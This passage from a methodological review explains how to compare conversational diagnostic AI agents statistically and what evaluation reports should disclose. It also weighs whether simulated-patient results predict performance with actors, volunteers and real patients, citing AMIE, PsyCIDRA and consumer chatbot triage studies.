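F was right in 67% of the 150 cases and G in 56%. McNemar's test ignores the 106 cases in which both agents were right or both were wrong, because they don't show which agent is better. In the other 44, F alone was right in 30 and G alone in 14. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). If the agents had reached the same totals on different sets of 150 patients, the usual test for independent groups would give p ≈ 0.06.

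A bootstrap interval shows how large the difference between the agents might be, which a p-value doesn't. A program draws 150 patients at random from the original 150, allowing repeats, and keeps both agents' results for each patient together. It calculates the difference in accuracy, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval, here roughly 2 to 19 percentage points. F is probably better, but its advantage could be trivial or large. If several cases describe the same patient, as twin cases do, the program should draw them as a group.

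Testing many pairs of agents will eventually produce a small p-value by luck. Five agents make ten pairs, and if all five were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 40%. Handler and colleagues compared five models without correcting for the number of tests and described those comparisons as exploratory. Holm's correction requires the smallest of ten p-values to be at most 0.005, so F's win over G would no longer count as significant.

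### Few cases and single runs

Intervals are wide when a test has only a few dozen cases. The table shows 95% intervals for an agent that gets 70% of its diagnoses right.

| Cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 30 | 52–83% |
| 100 | 60–78% |
| 300 | 65–75% |
| 1,000 | 67–73% |

The same applies to checks of the grader. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, a physician gave the same severity grade as the model graders to 14 of 20 facts (70%, with an interval of 48% to 86%). *DischargeBench* (2026) had physicians rate 20 shared conversations, and the interval for the correlation between their rankings ran from −0.09 to 0.49. The physicians may have ranked the conversations no more consistently than chance, so their agreement can't serve as a benchmark for the grader. In a small study, physicians can do all the grading. Independent physicians rated consultations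 from 60 scenarios in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), though 60 scenarios still leave a wide interval.

An agent's answers can also vary between runs, since one different question early on can change the rest of the interview. If an agent has a 70% chance of solving each of ten cases, runs with the same setup could produce scores anywhere from 40% to 90%.

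Repeated runs also distinguish between agents with the same average accuracy. One agent might solve the same 70% of cases every time, while another has a 70% chance of solving each case. The second would solve a given case in all of three runs only 34% of the time. Evaluators should run each case several times and report how often the conclusion changes. They should average the runs for each patient before calculating the confidence interval, because five interviews with each of 30 patients are not equivalent to interviews with 150 patients.

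### What a report must disclose

To judge an evaluation, readers need the following:

- the exact version of each agent, its prompt, reasoning setting and tools, the turn limit, and the dates of the runs
- the source and number of cases, how the evaluator selected them, the mix of diseases, and whether the models could have seen them in training
- the model and instructions behind the simulated patient, and the results of its acceptance test
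- the lists of relevant findings and acceptable diagnoses, and who wrote them
- the programs and database release used to assign codes, and the error rate in a hand-checked sample
- the grader's model and prompt, what information it had, and whether it or a model from the same developer was under test
- how many transcripts clinicians labeled for each agent, whether they worked without seeing the grader's verdicts, the four agreement counts, and how often the clinicians agreed with each other
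- every threshold, and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the results
- the number of runs per case and how much the results varied
- how many interviews crashed, hit the turn limit or ended without an answer, and how the evaluator scored them
- an interval for every main result, the number of cases that only one agent in each pair got right, and how many comparisons the evaluator made
- the transcripts with their verdicts, or the reason the evaluator can't release them

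## Comparing simulated results with interviews of people

Even a well-run simulation shows only how an agent interviews a program. People forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and decide what is worth mentioning, so an agent that asks a simulated patient enough questions may ask a person too few. Researchers have studied agents' interviews with trained actors, volunteers and, most recently, patients waiting to see a doctor. Establishing the right answer for each interview becomes harder as studies come closer to real care.

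### An exam with patient actors

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual format of the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which medical schools use to test clinical skills. A student works through a series of stations, often 8 to 12, each with a time limit and a task such as taking a history. At each station an actor plays a patient from a written scenario, and an examiner marks the student against a checklist. The scenario's writers know the diagnosis and which parts of the history matter, so an evaluator can score an interview with an actor in much the same way as one with a simulated patient.

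Google adapted this exam to test AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), its conversational diagnostic agent. In the final version of the study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), 20 actors in Canada and India played 159 patients. Each patient consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order, in text chats of up to 20 minutes each. The actors didn't know which was which. Afterwards, AMIE and the physician each listed three to ten possible diagnoses. Three specialists rated each consultation. They could see the true diagnosis and notes on what a good history should bring out.

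AMIE's list contained the correct diagnosis more often than the physicians' at every length from one entry to ten. Comparing long lists is unfair to the physicians, who listed only 5.4 diagnoses on average, but AMIE also did better on the first entry alone (p = 0.0017). The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 scales, including every scale for history-taking, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

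The physicians were at a disadvantage because they rarely consult by text chat and had only two practice sessions. The cases were also skewed toward patients with a disease. Only ten scenarios mainly described patients with no worrying new diagnosis, whereas much of primary care consists of ruling disease out.

The choice of actors matters more for judging an agent's questions. The actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, who would know what "jaw claudication" means and could report it precisely, so an agent whose jargon would confuse ordinary patients could still pass this exam. In a separate simulation, AMIE's accuracy fell with patients who had low English literacy.

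### Better questions or better interpretation?

Tu and colleagues also had AMIE diagnose each case from the physician's transcript, much as Ravenda and colleagues later moved interviews between models. AMIE was about as accurate with the physicians' transcripts as with its own, and with either it was more accurate than the physicians. Tu and colleagues conclude that AMIE gathered information about as well as the physicians did and interpreted it better.

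That result casts doubt on the history-taking ratings. Specialists preferred how AMIE took histories, but its interviews were no more useful for diagnosis. The specialists may have been responding to its manner, or to its longer and better-organized messages. An evaluator with only the ratings would have concluded that AMIE asked better questions.

The researchers also had AMIE diagnose from shortened versions of the conversations. Accuracy leveled off within the first ten turns, regardless of who had asked the questions. This may reflect the design of exam scenarios, which a candidate has to be able to solve in minutes, as much as the number of questions a real patient needs.

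The transcript test has limits. A model graded these diagnoses, though its results for the original comparison were close to the specialists'. AMIE ran on PaLM 2, which Google has long since replaced. The test also did not have physicians diagnose from AMIE's transcripts; doing so would show whether its interviews help a reader other than AMIE.

### AMIE without a diagnosis, and on video

The version of AMIE that Vedadi and colleagues tested in 2025 takes the history and leaves the diagnosis to a supervising physician. It first asks broad questions until it can form an initial differential, then asks questions that help distinguish between the candidate diagnoses, and finally summarizes the history so the patient can correct it. A second agent checks every message and removes individual medical advice. AMIE then drafts a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan. The supervisor edits the note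 and either approves a message to the patient or arranges a follow-up consultation.

In 60 scenarios with actors, the study compared AMIE with a group of physicians who had less than five years' experience and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The same ban on giving advice applied to all three. AMIE took better histories than either group and proposed better diagnoses and plans. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the physicians on many measures, possibly because they were more used to this kind of interview. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the setup probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

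This arrangement gives evaluators a convenient way to test whether the agent gathered enough evidence. The supervisor hasn't met the patient and must decide whether the transcript supports the proposed diagnosis. The share of cases the supervisor sends to follow-up for lack of evidence would directly measure incomplete questioning.

In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) let AMIE see and hear the patient. This version runs on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One agent talks, another plans what to ask, and a third watches for signs such as a cough or a wince. Fifteen professional actors played 100 scenarios with AMIE on video, AMIE by text, and ten physicians who kept their cameras off during video calls. Twenty other physicians rated the consultations, partly with a 20-point scoring guide written for each case. Such a guide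 comes closer to a coverage score than a general rating of history-taking does.

The raters judged AMIE on video to be at least as good as the physicians at history-taking, diagnosis, treatment planning and physical observation. The actors preferred AMIE for assessing and explaining conditions but preferred the physicians for rapport. In the 2025 text study, the actors had preferred AMIE on nearly everything, so some of its earlier advantage in empathy probably came from physicians having to type.

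Even on video, actors cannot portray some physical signs, such as a thickened artery at the temple. The researchers sorted signs by whether actors could portray them. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* addresses another artificial feature of the exam, the single meeting, by giving each patient three visits at least a day apart.

### Volunteers with no script

Mohammadi and colleagues tested PsyCIDRA, their pair of psychiatric agents, on simulated patients and human volunteers. They compared it with its underlying model, GPT-5.6 Terra, given plain instructions. The simulated patients came from PsyCPG profiles that the team had not used in development, and each had a diagnosis set in advance. The volunteers were 101 adults in Iran who talked about their own lives and had no preset diagnosis. A program randomly assigned each of them to one of the two interviewers.

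| | PsyCIDRA | Plain instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 81 simulated patients: first diagnosis has the exact code | 60.5% | 51.9% |
| 81 simulated patients: any listed diagnosis has the exact code | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Volunteers: agreement with psychologists on whether to issue a hypothesis | 79.6% of 49 | 65.4% of 52 |
| Volunteers with a diagnosis from the psychologists: agent listed it | 90.0% of 20 | 82.6% of 23 |

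The upper and lower halves of the table measure different things. Each simulated patient had a known diagnosis. For the volunteers, two psychologists read the transcripts, without interviewing anyone themselves, and judged whether each transcript supported a diagnosis and, if so, which one. The 79.6% agreement therefore means that PsyCIDRA usually reached the conclusion the psychologists thought the transcript supported. It doesn't show how often PsyCIDRA was right about the volunteers themselves.

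The 14-point advantage on issuing a hypothesis (39 of 49 volunteers against 34 of 52) could also be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference is about −3 to 31 points. In a fairer comparison, both diagnosing agents read all 101 transcripts. The psychologists withheld a diagnosis in 58 of them. PsyCIDRA's agent also withheld one in 39 of those 58, and the agent with plain instructions did so in 27. In the other 43 transcripts, the two agents listed the psychologists' diagnosis 37 and 36 times, respectively.

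In interviews with people, PsyCIDRA's clearest advantage was in withholding a diagnosis from those who had no disorder. The simulation could not show this because every simulated patient had one.

The results for questioning were less encouraging. In earlier simulations with the same model, switching to PsyCIDRA's interviewer without changing the diagnosing agent raised first-diagnosis accuracy from 73.6% to 83.0%. With volunteers, the psychologists rated that interviewer's diagnostic questions slightly lower than the plain version's (3.53 against 3.68 out of 5). PsyCIDRA's interviewer was rated higher for rapport and flow both in simulation and with volunteers.

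### Members of the public and their chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied what untrained people tell a chatbot. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine being in one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as having gallstones or bleeding around the brain. Participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites. All participants then chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

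Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the level of care about as well as the people using the models and was better at naming conditions.

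Accuracy dropped in two places. A relevant condition came up in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, and users often left it out of their final answer. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In nine of those 16, the user never added more symptoms, which a good interviewer would have asked for. Some of the drop before the final answer may also have occurred because users, unlike the researchers, didn't always ask the models directly for relevant conditions.

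Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model playing the user. The slopes below show how well the simulated scores for the ten scenarios predicted the human scores. A slope of 1 means that a scenario that scored 10 points higher in simulation scored 10 points higher with people, and a slope of 0 means no relationship.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
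| Relevant condition named by the model from the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition mentioned in conversations with people | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Slope for the level of care | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Slope for relevant conditions | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

Simulated scores were weakly related to people's choice of care and unrelated to the conditions people named. Simulated users also did much better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations. Their results varied too little, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Such extreme scores flatten a slope even when the simulation ranks the scenarios correctly, so the slopes for level of care may somewhat understate the relationship.

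The models' scores on licensing-exam questions were no better than simulations at predicting how well people would do when using the models. The models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions, while people using them scored below 20%.

The simple simulated user had the whole scenario and instructions not to invent symptoms, but no rules about what to withhold. It also gave the final answer, so part of the mismatch may come from how people choose among a chatbot's suggestions rather than from what they tell it. A more careful simulator might predict human results better, but its builders would have to show that. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions.

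### What a structured test can say

In a widely reported study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on written cases rather than patients. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, each with 16 variations. In 52% of the emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the case required. It recommended evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis and impending respiratory failure, although it recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that three physicians independently set the correct urgency levels, and that the tool overstated the urgency of 65% of the non-urgent cases.

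In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test forced the tool to pick one of four letters and discouraged clarifying questions. People don't use health chatbots that way, so the 52% figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT Health would miss an emergency in a conversation. The rate could be lower, because a question might reveal the danger, or higher, because a frightened person may leave out details that a clinician wrote into the test case.

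Some of the failures weren't caused by missing information, so more questions wouldn't fix them. Digital Health Insights reports a case in which the tool described the signs of early respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait.

Newer models have done better on other cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a structured test on respiratory problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency of 8% of high-risk cases, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Each figure is based on 50 responses, and the cases differ too much from those of Ramaswamy and colleagues for a comparison to measure progress.

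### Patients with an appointment

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE on people who needed care. At a primary care practice in Boston, 100 adults chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first half of the study and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one, but stepped in once to clarify symptoms and rule out a possible emergency.

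Eight weeks after the appointments, three internists who hadn't seen AMIE's output read the medical records of the 98 patients who had attended and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's first suggestion matched that diagnosis exactly or very closely in 56% of cases. Its first three suggestions included the diagnosis in 75% of cases, and its first seven in 90%.

The final diagnoses are a weaker standard than an actor's script. In 52 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis. The patients' clinicians had also received AMIE's transcript and its list of possible diagnoses before the appointment. In a survey, clinicians who had read this material thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of cases. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses it was compared with. Its accuracy did tend to be higher in cases without a confirming test, though not significantly.

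Three physicians per case also rated how well AMIE took the history. The table gives the number of patients with each median rating.

| Part of the history | Very favorable | Favorable | Neutral | Unfavorable | Not rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting complaint | 97 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Symptoms elsewhere in the body | 96 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Past medical history | 83 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Medication | 81 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
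| Family history | 43 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 43 |

These ratings are hard to reconcile with *AIPatient Arena*, where every model left out the past medical history in at least 62% of consultations. AMIE has separate phases for taking a history and checking hypotheses, which may explain much of the difference. The scoring also differed, since the Boston physicians gave an overall impression on a scale that combines thoroughness with fluency and professionalism, and they had no case-specific list of findings to check against. When AMIE skipped the family history, they usually considered the omission acceptable.

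The study can't show whether AMIE asked as much as a clinician would, because nobody scored the clinicians' questions. Raters compared AMIE's diagnoses with the clinicians' without knowing which were which. They judged them equally good in 67 cases, preferred the clinician's in 18 and AMIE's in 13. The clinicians had the advantage of a physical examination, the patient's record and AMIE's transcript.

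AMIE keeps a working differential during the conversation, so Brodeur and colleagues could follow its accuracy turn by turn. In successful conversations, the differential was much more accurate from the first turn and kept improving. In unsuccessful ones, it didn't improve, but AMIE's confidence still rose. The researchers suggest premature closure, meaning that AMIE settled on a diagnosis too early. The same pattern could appear if the failures were cases that can't be diagnosed through chat alone. The sample of failures is also small, since only ten of the final lists missed the diagnosis. Extending those conversations, or adding the missing findings, would help distinguish between these explanations.

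The patients were also easier to interview than most. The study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints, and required patients to have a computer and a single main complaint. Two people had to leave the study because the complaint in their record wasn't the one they wanted to discuss, whereas a simulated patient's opening complaint always matches its file.

### Which simulated results carry over

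Of the simulated results, ratings of communication have the best support from interviews with people. PsyCIDRA's interviewer was better at rapport and flow with both simulated patients and volunteers, and physicians rated AMIE's conversations highly with both actors and patients. Brodeur and colleagues take the strong ratings from Boston as a sign that results with actors carry over to real patients. But AMIE was using a much newer model by then, which could explain the ratings just as well. Patients also gave lower ratings than actors had, and fewer than half thought that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest. This distrust could make the history less complete if patients hold back sensitive facts, which actors have no reason to do.

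There is less evidence on diagnostic accuracy. AMIE did well with both actors and patients, but the studies used different models, cases and scoring. PsyCIDRA outperformed plain instructions in both settings, but the measures weren't equivalent. In the only direct test, Bean and colleagues found that neither simulated users nor exam questions predicted which conditions people would identify.

None of these studies measured coverage, premature closure or the share of supported conclusions in the same agent with both simulated patients and people. An agent that obtains 80% of the relevant findings from a simulated patient might obtain 75% or only 40% from a person. There is also no evidence that the agent with the best coverage in simulation would have the best coverage in a clinic.

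To compare simulated results with interviews of people, an evaluator could give volunteers without medical training the same case files that the simulated patients use. Several agents would interview both groups, and the evaluator would compare coverage by agent and by case. Real patients have no case file, so a clinician would have to interview each of them separately and list what the agent missed. The Boston study came close to this design, since 98 of the 100 patients saw a clinician within days. The only change needed was for the clinicians to take their own histories before reading AMIE's.
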